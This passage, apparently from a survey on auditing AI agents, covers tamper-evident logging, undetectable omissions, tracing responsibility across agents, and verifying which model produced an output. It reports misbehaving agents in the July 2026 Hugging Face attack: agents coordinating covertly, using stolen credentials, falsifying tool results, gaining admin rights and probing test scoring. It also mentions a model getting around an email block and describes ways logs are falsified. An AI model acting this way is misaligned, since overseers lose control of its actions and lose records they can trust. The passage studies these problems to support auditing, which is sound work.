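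On simulated workloads of 10,000 events, the full system took a median of 47.6 microseconds and stored 512 bytes per event, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. The event that closes each batch took about 30 milliseconds because the recorder had to prepare a blockchain transaction, which a company could do in the background. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate the fees for 100,000 events at $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. The company with 300,000 entries a day would pay about $7 a day on the cheaper network and store about 154 megabytes. The fees depend on assumed prices, but cost is clearly not the main obstacle.

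To test detection, they tampered with a log at ten positions.

| Tampering | Chain only | Chain and Merkle tree | With anchoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Editing an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Showing a second, separate history | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed edits and deletions only at the last event, which has no successor to expose the change. These figures mostly follow from the mathematics. The 100% in the middle column also assumes that the attacker does not alter the tree's stored hashes. A company that controls the whole log could rebuild both the tree and the chain, and only the anchored root would then reveal the change.

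Bindschaedler and colleagues think storing the root on a blockchain is worthwhile when the parties to a dispute have not agreed in advance whom to trust. For an internal audit, they consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient, and two firms that have agreed on an auditor may do better with a timestamping authority or a public log. They did not test the alternatives.

Bindschaedler and colleagues list several further limits. An attacker who has taken over the computer can write false new entries. An operator can delay anchoring, so someone has to check that the roots arrive on time. If the company loses the events themselves, the root proves that a log existed but not what it contained. Most importantly, the recorder guarantees the integrity of the events it records, but not that every event reaches it. They state that completeness is not a goal.

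### Events that never reached the log

Integrity methods compare the log with an earlier version of itself, so they cannot detect that an event was never logged.

Zhao gives a short proof that no method that reads only the log can soundly confirm that every email had approval. The proof compares two versions of what the agent did in March. In one, it sent three emails, all with approval. In the other, it also sent a fourth without approval, and its software left that email out of the log. The two logs are identical, and so are their hashes, signatures and anchored roots. The method must therefore give the same verdict in both cases, and confirming approval would be wrong in the second.

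Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to aider, a coding agent, and made aider's software falsify the log while writing it. In 14 runs the software left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs.

They also found unplanned omissions. SWE-agent, a widely used research agent, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several in one reply, the software rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. It rejected replies for this or one other reason in 19 of 28 runs with one model. Every resulting log looked orderly, so a reader had no reason to suspect a gap.

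More careful reading would not have helped much. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 logs and tested whether three language models and a human panel could tell the altered logs from the originals. The best model flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. The human panel flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals.

Dai and colleagues got much better results with a second record. Their test environment kept its own ledger of the messages between the agent's software and the model, and the programs the agent ran. They compared the log with this ledger, treating items missing from the log as omissions and items found only in the log as fabrications. On runs with a model they had not used before, and with rules fixed in advance, this comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of 84 unaltered logs. However, the researchers controlled the ledger.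 A company that controls both records could falsify both, so ideally someone else should keep the second one. The model provider is a candidate, since its stored copies of the model calls matched the ledger exactly.

In one of Zhao's constructed examples, the mail gateway's log serves as the second record. The agent's log has a valid signature and lists three emails, but the gateway's log lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. To learn who sent the fourth email, the auditor needs the gateway to record which program connected to it.

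Numbering events can also help an auditor detect omissions. If the record contains entries 41 and 43 but not 42, an entry is missing. But if the recorder assigns the numbers, an event that never reaches it gets no number and leaves no gap. Numbers assigned outside the recorder are more useful. For example, if the server that issues permissions numbers each permission, an auditor can ask what happened under each one.

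Some designers route every action through one checkpoint and claim that this prevents omissions. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) calls its records "complete by construction", though this holds at most for decisions that pass through the architecture. To make the checkpoint harder to bypass, Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running it in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can prove to outsiders which program it is running, but they have not built this.

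*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) instead proposes moving the record to the service the agent calls. The service signs a receipt for what it observed, encrypts it so only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public Merkle log. The company that runs the agent cannot forge the receipt because it lacks the service's key. A receipt takes about 0.45 milliseconds of computing time and 467 bytes, not counting the delay in sending it to the log.

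This would be strong evidence for the calls it covers, but an agent that avoids participating services leaves no receipts. Also, if a log holds twenty receipts but returns only ten, those ten still pass every check. Owners can guard against incomplete answers by searching several logs or downloading an entire log. The bigger problem is that services have little reason to take part, and Figuera puts current adoption at zero.

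### Personal data in the record

Full records hold customers' data, and a second record of the same events adds another copy. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to hold no more personal data than they need. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) explains that people also have a right to erasure in cases such as when they withdraw consent or the data are no longer necessary, subject to a list of exceptions. These rules also apply to logs, because the GDPR treats logging itself as data processing, as *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026) notes. In 2022, Belgian regulators reprimanded an organisation for keeping too much information about erasure requests in its logs.

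Deleting an event from a simple hash chain would break the chain. Designers therefore store each event's content separately and chain only its hash, so that the company can delete the content without breaking the chain. *Federated Sovereign Transport Protocol (FSTP)* (2026) takes this approach but leaves open whether it satisfies the law in a given country. One technical reason it might not is that short content can be guessed from its hash. If the content is only an eight-digit account number, a computer can quickly hash all 100 million possibilities and find the match. Designers can prevent this by adding a random value to the content before hashing it, provided the company deletes that value along with the content.

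Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder can also encrypt the content of each event with a separate key. This allows selective disclosure: an auditor who needs three events out of a thousand receives three keys, and the Merkle proofs show that those events are the ones the company recorded. Without an event's key, the auditor can see, for example, that the mail tool ran at a certain time but not whether anyone approved the call. The auditor also depends on the company to hand over the right keys.

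Encryption also makes erasure easier, because destroying a key makes every copy of the data unreadable. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) notes that this includes backups the company cannot rewrite. But in the recorder, destroying one event's key is not enough, because anyone with the key for the whole batch can recompute it. The company has to destroy the batch key, which also makes the other 99 events unreadable unless it first re-encrypts the ones it wants to keep. The batch key has the same problem, because anyone with the master key can generate it again.

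Derived data are harder to erase than the original message. *Forget the Lineage* deals with agents' memories, which often summarise many earlier messages. Its strictest rule erases every memory that drew on an erased message. If users erase a share $p$ of messages, a memory based on $f$ of them survives with probability $(1-p)^f$. With 1% of messages erased, a note based on four has a 96% chance of surviving, but a summary based on 200 has only a 13% chance. A few requests could therefore erase most of the evidence an auditor needs to establish what the agent remembered when it acted.

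After an erasure, the hash still shows that an event existed and where it stood in the sequence, but auditors can no longer check any rule that depends on the event's content. A company could exploit this by destroying the key to an incriminating email and citing an erasure request. The log should therefore record the erasure itself, with its date and legal basis. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) treats erasure as a logged event after which no later event may disclose the person's data, with exceptions for purposes such as audit and fraud prevention. The company might rely on such an exception to keep the incriminating email until the complaint is settled.

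## Tracing an action to the agents and people responsible

Even a complete, tamper-evident log may not show who was responsible for an action. Logs usually record which program carried out the action. If that program was acting for another agent, and that agent for a person, the auditor also needs a record of how they are linked.

### Where the chain breaks

Suppose an employee asks the company's writing agent to prepare an offer for a customer. The writing agent delegates the research to a second agent, which finds another firm's lookup tool and calls it. The tool sends the customer's name to an outside data service. The customer finds out and complains.

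The data service can identify only the tool maker, whose server contacted it. The tool maker can identify the research agent. The research agent's log shows the call to the tool, but not that the writing agent ordered the research. So nobody can follow the records from the data service back to the employee, and even the company would have to guess the connection from the timestamps.

The example adapts one by Nian and colleagues, who describe other ways an action can become hard to trace. Agents choose some tools while they run, so an auditor needs to know which tool and version the agent selected. People also copy agents' output into reports and ticketing systems, which strip out information about its origin. When several firms are involved, each may hold only part of the record.

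A chain can also look complete but be misleading. If several users share an agent's stored state, the agent can reuse material from one user's task in another's, even without an attack. The log would then list the second user, although the material came from the first.

### Attribution completeness and chain depth

Nian and colleagues measure how much of the chain survives. Let $\rho(s)$ be the true responsibility chain for action $s$, from the program that carried it out back to the person who started the task. Let $\hat\rho(s)$ be the part that an auditor can recover, counting back from that program until the first gap. *Attribution completeness* is the share of relevant actions whose whole chain the auditor can recover:

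$$\mathrm{AC} = \frac{|\{s \in S_{rel} : |\hat\rho(s)| = |\rho(s)|\}|}{|S_{rel}|}$$

*Attribution chain depth* is the average length of the recovered part:

$$\mathrm{ACD} = \frac{1}{|S_{rel}|}\sum_{s \in S_{rel}} |\hat\rho(s)|$$

Suppose the offer involved four relevant actions, and the software did not log the delegation.

| Action | True chain | Recovered links |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The writing agent delegates the research | Writing agent, employee | 0 of 2 |
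| The tool queries the data service | Tool, research agent, writing agent, employee | 2 of 4 |
| The research agent saves the result | Research agent, writing agent, employee | 1 of 3 |
| The writing agent sends the offer | Writing agent, employee | 2 of 2 |

Only one chain in four is complete, so attribution completeness is 0.25. The chain depth is (0 + 2 + 1 + 2) / 4 = 1.25, while the true chains have an average length of 2.75. If the software logged the delegation with a number, and the research agent's entries repeated that number, completeness would rise to 1 and depth to 2.75.

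Chain depth is hard to interpret on its own, because a system with longer chains can score higher while losing more links. The count also stops at the first gap. If the log named the tool, the writing agent and the employee but not the research agent, the depth for the query would be 1, although the auditor would know whose task it was. Nian and colleagues use depth only as a diagnostic and set their threshold on completeness.

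### Proving who sent a request, and for whom

A company may run thousands of copies of one model at once, so the model's name does not identify a particular agent. Each running copy (an instance) needs its own identity, which the software that starts the agent can create.

1. It gives the instance a new identifier and a pair of keys, a private one for signing and a public one for checking signatures.
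2. It enters the public key in a register, with the model version, the task, the company that runs the agent and the agent or person that started it.
3. It keeps the private key where the model cannot read it, so that another agent cannot talk the model into revealing it.
4. When the agent finishes, it disables the key but keeps the register entry for auditors.

An identity shows which agent acted, but not on whose authority. In 2025, Tobin South and colleagues proposed delegation tokens to establish that authority. According to Nian and colleagues, the proposal combines signed tokens with machine-readable policies.

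1. The employee signs in, and the company's identity service issues a signed token. It names the employee and the writing agent, lists what the agent may do (read this customer's record, write to this customer) and expires that evening.
2. The writing agent requests a narrower token for the research agent, which allows only the research. The new token refers to the old one.
3. The research agent presents its token to the lookup tool, which checks the signature, the expiry date and the permissions.
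4. Each party stores the token's identifier with its log entry. An auditor can then follow the references back to the employee.

The identity service has to refuse any token with broader permissions than the token it derives from. Otherwise an agent could gain a permission by delegating to another agent and asking for the result.

A token that works for anyone who holds it can be stolen and used, much like a password. Signed web requests reduce this risk. The usual standard is HTTP Message Signatures, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published as RFC 9421 in 2024.

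1. The agent's software selects the parts of the request to protect, such as the address, the method (reading or writing, for example) and a hash of the content.
2. It adds the time and the identifier of its key, and signs the whole.
3. It sends the signature and the list of protected parts along with the request.
4. The receiving service looks up the public key, rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and checks the signature.

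If the token names the agent's key, a thief who has only the token cannot use it, because the signature will not match. The signature protects only the parts of the request that it covers. If the software leaves out the hash of the content, somebody could replace the content in transit and the signature would still verify. The service should also reject old or repeated signatures, so that eavesdroppers cannot resend a request they have intercepted.

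In the example, the tool maker's server sends the request to the data service, so the request carries the tool maker's signature. The service can learn about the research agent only if the tool maker also passes on the token. This requires cooperation between firms that use different software. Nian and colleagues say it is an open problem to capture the full chain without making every agent framework adopt the same log format.

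### Permission and causation

Tokens and signatures can prove that an agent had permission to act and that its key signed a request, but not that the agent caused the outcome under investigation. Nian and colleagues make this distinction and consider the problem of tracing causes across several agents largely unsolved. They also note that delegation tokens cover the moment of authorisation but not the rest of the run.

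Permissions alone are not reliable evidence of who caused a leak. If an email discloses a customer's account number, two agents may both have had permission to read that customer's record, even though the number came from a template that an employee had pasted together. An agent with a stolen password can also cause a leak that nobody authorised.

Responsibility is harder to trace when every agent stays within its permissions. Suppose the research agent wrongly reports that the customer has agreed to share their data, and the writing agent relies on this and passes the data on. The tokens are valid, and the log names the writing agent as the sender. The auditor can trace the error to the research agent only if the record shows which information the writing agent relied on. Nian and colleagues say that current records show what each step did but not what it depended on, which an auditor has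 to infer.

When several components produce an outcome together, Nian and colleagues replace the chain with a graph. An arrow runs from one component to another if the first's output influenced the second's action. Completeness then means recovering the relevant part of the graph. This extension is sensible, but influence is hard to establish from a log. An entry can show that the writing agent read the report, but not that the agent would have withheld the data if it hadn't. Testing that would require rerunning the decision without the report.

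Even a full causal graph would not determine who is to blame. The company might hold the writing agent's operator responsible for not checking the customer's consent, or the employee for choosing an agent that didn't check it.

### Recovering the author from the text

Sometimes only the finished text survives. For such cases, Nian, Zhao and colleagues developed *implicit execution tracing*, which marks text as an agent writes it. A language model produces text in tokens (words or parts of words) and usually has several plausible choices for the next one. The method slightly shifts the probabilities of these choices using a secret key for each agent. Readers don't notice the shifts, but over a long passage the shifts form a pattern.

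An auditor who holds the register of keys moves a window along the text and scores each stretch against every key. A change in the best-matching key probably marks where one agent's contribution ends and another's begins. Nian and colleagues report tests with four to six agents arranged in a chain, a star or a tree.

| Measure | What it describes | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token attribution accuracy | Share of tokens assigned to the right agent | 0.818 to 0.867 |
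| Segment overlap | Shared length of the true and recovered passages, divided by the length they cover together | 0.814 to 0.843 |
| Transition similarity | Agreement on which agent's text follows which | 0.912 to 0.949 |
| Agent-level attribution without identities | Attribution after the researchers removed all agent identifiers | 21.51% to 24.45% |

In a 400-token email, the first result means that the method would assign between 53 and 73 tokens to the wrong agent. The segment overlap is equivalent to placing a 100-token passage about nine tokens too late. This is accurate enough to suggest which agent wrote most of a paragraph, but not to establish which one inserted an account number, which takes up only a few tokens. The model also can't reword an account number, so the number can carry little or no mark of its own.

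The last result is much weaker. Other methods scored between 0% and 4.17% in the same test, and Nian and colleagues describe their score as "non-trivial". But if the task were only to pick the right agent, random guessing would succeed 25% of the time with four agents and about 17% of the time with six. The other methods scored so far below this that the measure is probably stricter, though *Auditable Agents* does not define it. The measure also differs from token accuracy, so the two figures do not show how much accuracy the method loses when names disappear. Whether or not the measure is stricter, a score below 25% could give an investigator a lead but could not justify holding a particular agent responsible.

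The method also identifies only authors. It recovers the order of passages in the final text, but not which agent instructed which, who sent the text, or whether the sender was allowed to. If one agent rewrites another's draft, the mark will probably point to the agent that rewrote it. The method works only on text from agents whose software adds marks. Nian and colleagues tested it against accidental damage, such as shuffled boundaries and redacted details, but not against an attacker who tries to remove or imitate the mark. So far the evidence comes only from the group that developed the method.

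### The Hugging Face investigation

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the largest public case of attribution among agents. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills, and meant to isolate them from one another. About 1,200 of them found they could exchange messages through a shared store of software packages. About 700 of these joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

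METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI by a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research and two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models. OpenAI published its own report the same day. The three investigators had not seen it beforehand and did not check its claims.

Their two main sources were a copy of the message board, whose 1.2 million entries they pieced together into more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' runs, with actions and reasoning text. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they could not query the model that most of the agents ran on.

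#### How they identified the participants

The agents chose their own names on the board, often based on their task numbers. Anyone could post under any name, so the investigators had to link the names to runs.

1. OpenAI searched its ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July for the board's storage location. This produced 1,196 transcripts, and hence the figure of about 1,200 agents.
2. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read the transcripts and marked those in which an agent attacked Hugging Face or did something that clearly served the attack. This produced the figure of about 700.
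3. To check for missing transcripts, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and had AI agents look for their authors. They found the exact action behind 93 messages, and the agent but not the exact action behind six more. One remained unexplained.

METR concludes that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. That is plausible, but with one failure in 100, the true share could also be about 95%. The check also counts messages rather than agents. An agent that posted only once would barely affect the result, so the set could be missing a larger share of the agents than of the messages.

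Even so, the count of 1,200 is more reliable than the count of 700, because it came from a text search, which is easy to repeat. The count of 700 depends on a model's judgement, and a similar search by the same model missed a known case of tampering. The count of 700 also groups together very different roles, since some of those counted coordinated the attack while others may have taken part only briefly.

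OpenAI first selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators traced a sample of messages, they found that most of the agents that had written them were missing from this set. OpenAI checked and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity, then supplied the larger set. A company that selects only the runs it already suspects can unintentionally leave out most of the participants.

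#### Identity among the agents

The agents themselves ran into the same identity problem. On 13 July, one of them announced that it had accidentally posted as another agent and triggered an unwanted reaction. Some agents then began to sign their messages. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and signed 429 messages, less than 1% of all messages on the board.

A signature showed that a message came from whoever had first claimed the name, but nothing linked that name to a particular run. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. If OpenAI had issued a key to each instance and the message store had required signatures, the investigators could have looked up most authors directly. The model's name did little to narrow down who wrote a message, because about 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of the same internal research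 model.

The agents used valid Hugging Face credentials that they had found exposed on the internet, so a log of accounts alone would also have misled an investigator by pointing to the credentials' owners. One agent picked a stolen credential because its account looked established and so more likely to get a request approved. Signed requests might have stopped this kind of misuse, but not the later stages, in which the agents ran their own code inside Hugging Face's systems.

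#### Who influenced whom

No person had authorized the delegation on the board. One agent, the coordinator, sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed on parts of the work. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received an assignment that originated with the coordinator. A chain of tokens would have linked each agent directly to OpenAI's test and left out the coordinator.

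To trace influence, the investigators had a model match messages with the agents that read them and rate from 1 to 5 how much each agent changed its behaviour in response. The result is closer to a causal graph than a list of senders and recipients would be. But the ratings are a model's judgement, and nobody reran an agent without the message to check them.

The order of events was also uncertain, because the transcripts had no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the time. In tests, the median error was about 12 seconds, but the worst estimate was about nine hours off. Such errors can change which agent appears to have acted first. At least three agents seem to have falsified tool results before the agent whose method spread on the board did, but METR acknowledges that the estimated times may be wrong.

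#### What they could not determine

At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained tool calls that an agent had falsified, so the recorded command or result differed from what had happened. These were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler cases in which a transcript would link an agent to the wrong action.

They also could not rule out that agents had deleted or changed messages. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board, agents had gained administrator rights over systems that ran the message store. METR considers significant changes unlikely. The transcripts also lack almost 10% of the agents' activity on the board, partly because some runs were reset to an earlier state. A reset also wiped the agent's memory, so asking the agent would not have filled the gap. One agent came across its own messages and did not remember sending them.

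Some agents communicated through other channels, and a small part of the activity may have come from other models. The investigators could not tell whether the coordinating agent had invented one important technique or put it together from others' results.

The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis, and about 5% of the agents in the attack were instances of the same model. They found that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. This is an example of the concern Ghanem and Al-Bander raise about auditors that share components with the systems they audit.

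The investigation provides the least information about the people involved. According to OpenAI, agents were already exchanging messages through the package store on 26 June. On 4 July their traffic caused an outage, and OpenAI paused a number of tests. On 6 July it replaced the store, which erased the earlier messages, and on 7 July it approved a restart. To assign responsibility, an auditor would want to know who approved the restart and what that person knew about the earlier messages. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards and investigation process, so METR could trace messages to agents but did not examine those decisions.

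## Replaying a decision and verifying which model made it

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could read what the agents had done but could not query the model behind most of them. An auditor with access to the model can give it the recorded inputs again. In the email case, this could help show whether the model named in the log wrote the text with the spelled-out account number, and whether it often gets around a block this way. The auditor could also change an input to test the agent's stated reason for an action. But a rerun often produces different text, even when nobody has tampered with the log.

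### Replaying the record and rerunning the model

An auditor can replay the record without calling the model. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes software that stores each response from the model or a tool under a hash of the request. During a replay, the software repeats the agent's steps and uses the stored response whenever a request's hash matches a stored one. The replay therefore always reaches the same state, and it doesn't resend any email the agent sent. A strict mode exposes components that depend on anything outside the log. For example, a component that reads the current time passes a permissive replay but fails a strict one.

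Such a replay shows what happened, provided the record is accurate. If somebody put a false response in the log, the replay will reproduce it.

Rerunning the model shows what it tends to do. Suppose the auditor gives the model the blocked draft and the reason for the block 100 times, and the model spells out the account number in 30 of its answers. Evasion is then a common response. But finding no evasions in 100 reruns would not prove the log false, because a behaviour that occurs in 3% of runs has about a 5% chance of never appearing in that many.

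Rerunning an agent's decision also requires responses from its tools. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), a paper on agents that investigate transactions, points out that a rerun with stored tool responses tests something different from a rerun with live tools, whose data may have changed. Stored responses reproduce the original data, but only for the calls the agent originally made. If the agent queries another table in the rerun, there is no stored response, and the auditor has to simulate one or stop the rerun.

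The auditor also has to decide what counts as a match, because an agent can reach the same decision through different calls. Two runs might produce the same email even though only one read the customer's file.

### Why the same input can give a different output

The software that runs a language model usually picks each token at random, using probabilities from the model. Fixing the seed, the number that starts the random number generator, makes these picks repeatable. Setting the temperature to 0 makes the software always pick the most probable token. With either setting, the text often still differs between runs because the probabilities shift slightly.

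The shifts come from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, for example:

$$(1000 + 4) + 4 \;\to\; 1000 + 4 \;\to\; 1000$$
$$1000 + (4 + 4) \;\to\; 1000 + 8 \;\to\; 1010$$

In the top line, 1004 rounds down to 1000 twice. In the bottom line, 1008 rounds up to 1010.

The order of the additions changes because servers process requests from many users together, in batches. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding four numbers on a graphics processor (GPU). If the request is alone, two parts of the processor each add one pair and then combine the results. If there are four requests, each part handles whole requests, adding the four numbers in each from left to right. The agent's output can therefore depend on how busy the server was, which neither the agent nor the company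 using it can see.

Most rounding differences don't change the text. But when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text then continues from a different word. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds this divergence especially pronounced in reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer.

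Over a long run, even rare differences add up. If each step has a 99% chance of matching the original, the chance that all of 100 steps match is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

For ten steps it is about 90%. This is only a rough estimate, because the formula assumes that the steps are independent and equally likely to fail, and real steps are not.

Rounding is a small change to the same model, but *NovaFabric* points out that providers also change a model's weights, or the routing of requests between models, without notice. A rerun may then test a different model under the same name. A company can reduce this risk by requesting a fixed ("pinned") version and recording it with the seed, if the provider offers both.

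### What repeatable output costs

In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab measured how much batching affects a model's output. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, it gave the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and generated 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

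They then replaced the standard kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the GPU, with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical.

Batch invariance made the software slower. In a separate test with a smaller model on one GPU, the standard software took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short texts. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds and an improved one took 42 seconds, about 60% longer than the standard software. The researchers had put little effort into optimising the batch-invariant versions.

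Developers of other software soon adopted the method. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes its addition to SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. According to *IsoMoE* (2026), SGLang processes up to 52% less text in the same time when its deterministic mode is on. Zhao and colleagues measured a drop of up to 74% with vLLM, which also serves models. The models and workloads differ, so these figures don't show that the slowdown has grown. In *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed repeatable output slowed a whole batch of 11 by 56%, which is a problem for a company that wants repeatable output only for consequential decisions.

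*LLM-42* generates text at full speed, rechecks it in a fixed form and redoes any part that differs. *MarginGate* (2026) rechecks only tokens where the choice was close. Zhao and colleagues keep the fast kernels and pad every batch to the same size while the model is writing. They processed 15% to 324% more text than with batch-invariant kernels, but the padding wastes computation when few users are active. They tested repeatability on only eight tokens per prompt, which could miss later differences, since the Feynman texts first diverged at the 103rd token. However, the probabilities also matched exactly, which is a stricter test than matching words.

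These methods generally guarantee the same output only on the same setup. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) reports tests of one model under 12 combinations of batch size and number of GPUs. On a set of competition problems, the standard software gave an average of 12 different outputs per problem, and batch-invariant kernels still gave 7.87. All 12 combinations agreed only when the order of addition across GPUs was also fixed. Changing the type of GPU can also change the output, though *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports identical results on three GPU generations for one major part of the computation.

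A provider can also leave its fast software alone and record the conditions under which it ran. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that the same conditions gave identical results down to the last bit, except with certain kernels for compressed models. An auditor would need to know:

- the type of GPU
- the exact weights, in the compressed form used, if any
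- how the provider split the model across GPUs
- the versions of all the software, including any custom kernels
- the batch size at each step

Only the batch size changes constantly, and recording it adds one number per step to the log. The auditor also needs the seed and sampling settings to repeat the choice of tokens. Recording these details seems the better option for audits, because the provider runs the slow recomputation only when somebody asks a question. It requires the provider's cooperation, since a company that rents the model cannot record them itself.

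### Checking a logged output without an exact replay

A log may record the wrong model or setup even when no one is being dishonest. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, describe a bug at Anthropic that for weeks stopped its software from picking the most probable tokens. They also cite tests of outside providers serving the open model Kimi K2, in which some providers' tool calls had only a 61% to 72% match with those of the reference version. Such differences could change what an agent does.

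Their main method, Token-DiFR, tolerates rounding differences. It works as follows.

1. The provider generates the text with a known seed, and the log keeps the prompt, text, seed and settings.
2. The auditor feeds the prompt and the whole logged text to a trusted copy of the model, which gives a score for every possible token at each position.
3. The auditor adds the random noise that the seed produces and notes which token would have won.
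4. If the logged token is a different one, the auditor measures how far behind it was.
5. The auditor averages these gaps and compares them with those from runs known to be honest.

For a logged token $t^*$ and the auditor's own choice $\hat t$, the gap is

$$\delta = (\ell_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}) - (\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*})$$

where $\ell$ is the model's score, $g$ the noise and $T$ the temperature. Rounding produces an occasional small gap, while a different model or setting produces more or larger ones.

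More than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The auditor scores the logged text instead of writing a new one, so one mismatch doesn't affect the tokens after it. If the auditor had to regenerate a 400-token email, the whole email would match only about 0.03% of the time at that rate.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three open models, mostly against small changes to the setup. They measured how well the scores separated honest from altered setups, with false alarms limited to at most 1% of honest batches. On their scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result was above 0.999 within 300 tokens for a model compressed to 4 bits per weight, a common way to save money. Compressing only the model's working memory to 8 bits typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. With one model on mixed types of GPU, the basic score could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0.

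One email may therefore be long enough to reveal heavy compression, and probably a different model, but not a subtle change. False alarms also limit what a single result can prove. A company that checked 10,000 honest runs a day at a 1% false alarm rate would flag about 100 of them.

#### Fingerprints of the model's internal activity

TOPLOC, which Ong and colleagues proposed in 2025, needs no shared seed. The provider stores the 128 largest values from the model's last internal layer, and the auditor recomputes them from the logged text. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes training a model on computers its developers did not control, reports that such checks run up to 100 times faster than generating the text.

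Karvonen and colleagues say that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models fails to detect compression. In their tests, a classifier trained on TOPLOC's values did detect it, so the threshold seems to be the weakness. Their alternative, Activation-DiFR, stores a short random summary of the model's internal values. It detected 4-bit compression from two tokens, with a score above 0.999. In their hardest comparison, with different GPUs and 8-bit working memory, it needed 7.25 bytes per token to reach about 0.999, compared with 32 for TOPLOC.

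These fingerprints show that the model processed a text, but not that it wrote it, which is a serious gap when a log is disputed. A company could write any text, run it through the correct model and store a fingerprint that matches perfectly. Token-DiFR can expose the substitution, because text written by somebody else will rarely match the tokens the model would choose with the given seed. This works only if the company could not choose the seed after writing the text.

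#### How many records to check

An auditor can draw records at random instead of checking them all. If a share $p$ of records is false, and a check always recognises a false one, the chance that $k$ checks find at least one is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Cankaya calculates that checking 3,200 randomly chosen records would give a 96% chance of catching a provider that misreports 0.1% of its records. He has also built a program that reproduces the GPU's rounding on ordinary processors, and estimates that tens to hundreds of these processors would be enough for such sampling. So far he has validated the program on one small model and only for NVIDIA's GPUs. Sampling suits a general review of a provider, but if only the record of the disputed email is false, a random sample will almost certainly miss it, so the auditor has to check that record directly.

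### Models with secret weights

All of these checks need the model's weights, so outsiders cannot run them on most leading commercial models. Cryptographic proofs could in principle let a provider show that it ran the right model without revealing the weights. One system that Karvonen and colleagues cite would take about 18 days to generate the proofs for a 2,000-token answer, not counting preparation. Newer systems are much faster, at least on small models.

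Without the weights or a proof, an auditor can only compare answers. *KBF* (2026) describes a test that compares a reseller's answers with those from the developer's official service. The test detected all 155 economically important substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 honest comparisons, though with so few, the false alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 17%. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses a harder case, in which a provider sends only some requests to a cheaper model.

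To check whether a service is running the open model it claims to run, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, compare its answers with those of an authentic local copy. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study in which 11 of 31 commercial services for Llama models gave answers statistically incompatible with the reference weights.

These tests send new questions to a service and show which model it is running now. They provide little evidence of which model wrote an email in March, unless someone also ran them then and kept the results.

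### After the provider retires the model

Once a provider withdraws a model, customers cannot rerun it unless the weights are public and someone has kept a copy. If the provider also deletes the weights and no other copy exists, nobody can rerun the model, and stored seeds and fingerprints lose most of their value because an auditor has nothing to compare them with.

| Auditor's question | With the record alone | With the weights and setup too |
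| --- | --- | --- |
| Did approval come before the email? | Answerable, if the log recorded both | The same |
| Did the claimed model write the text? | Only on the provider's word | Testable with a seed fixed in advance |
| How often does the model evade a block? | Only from earlier tests or other logged runs | Testable with new runs |

Testing the successor model instead may not reproduce the behavior in the complaint, because the developer may have trained the successor to avoid it.

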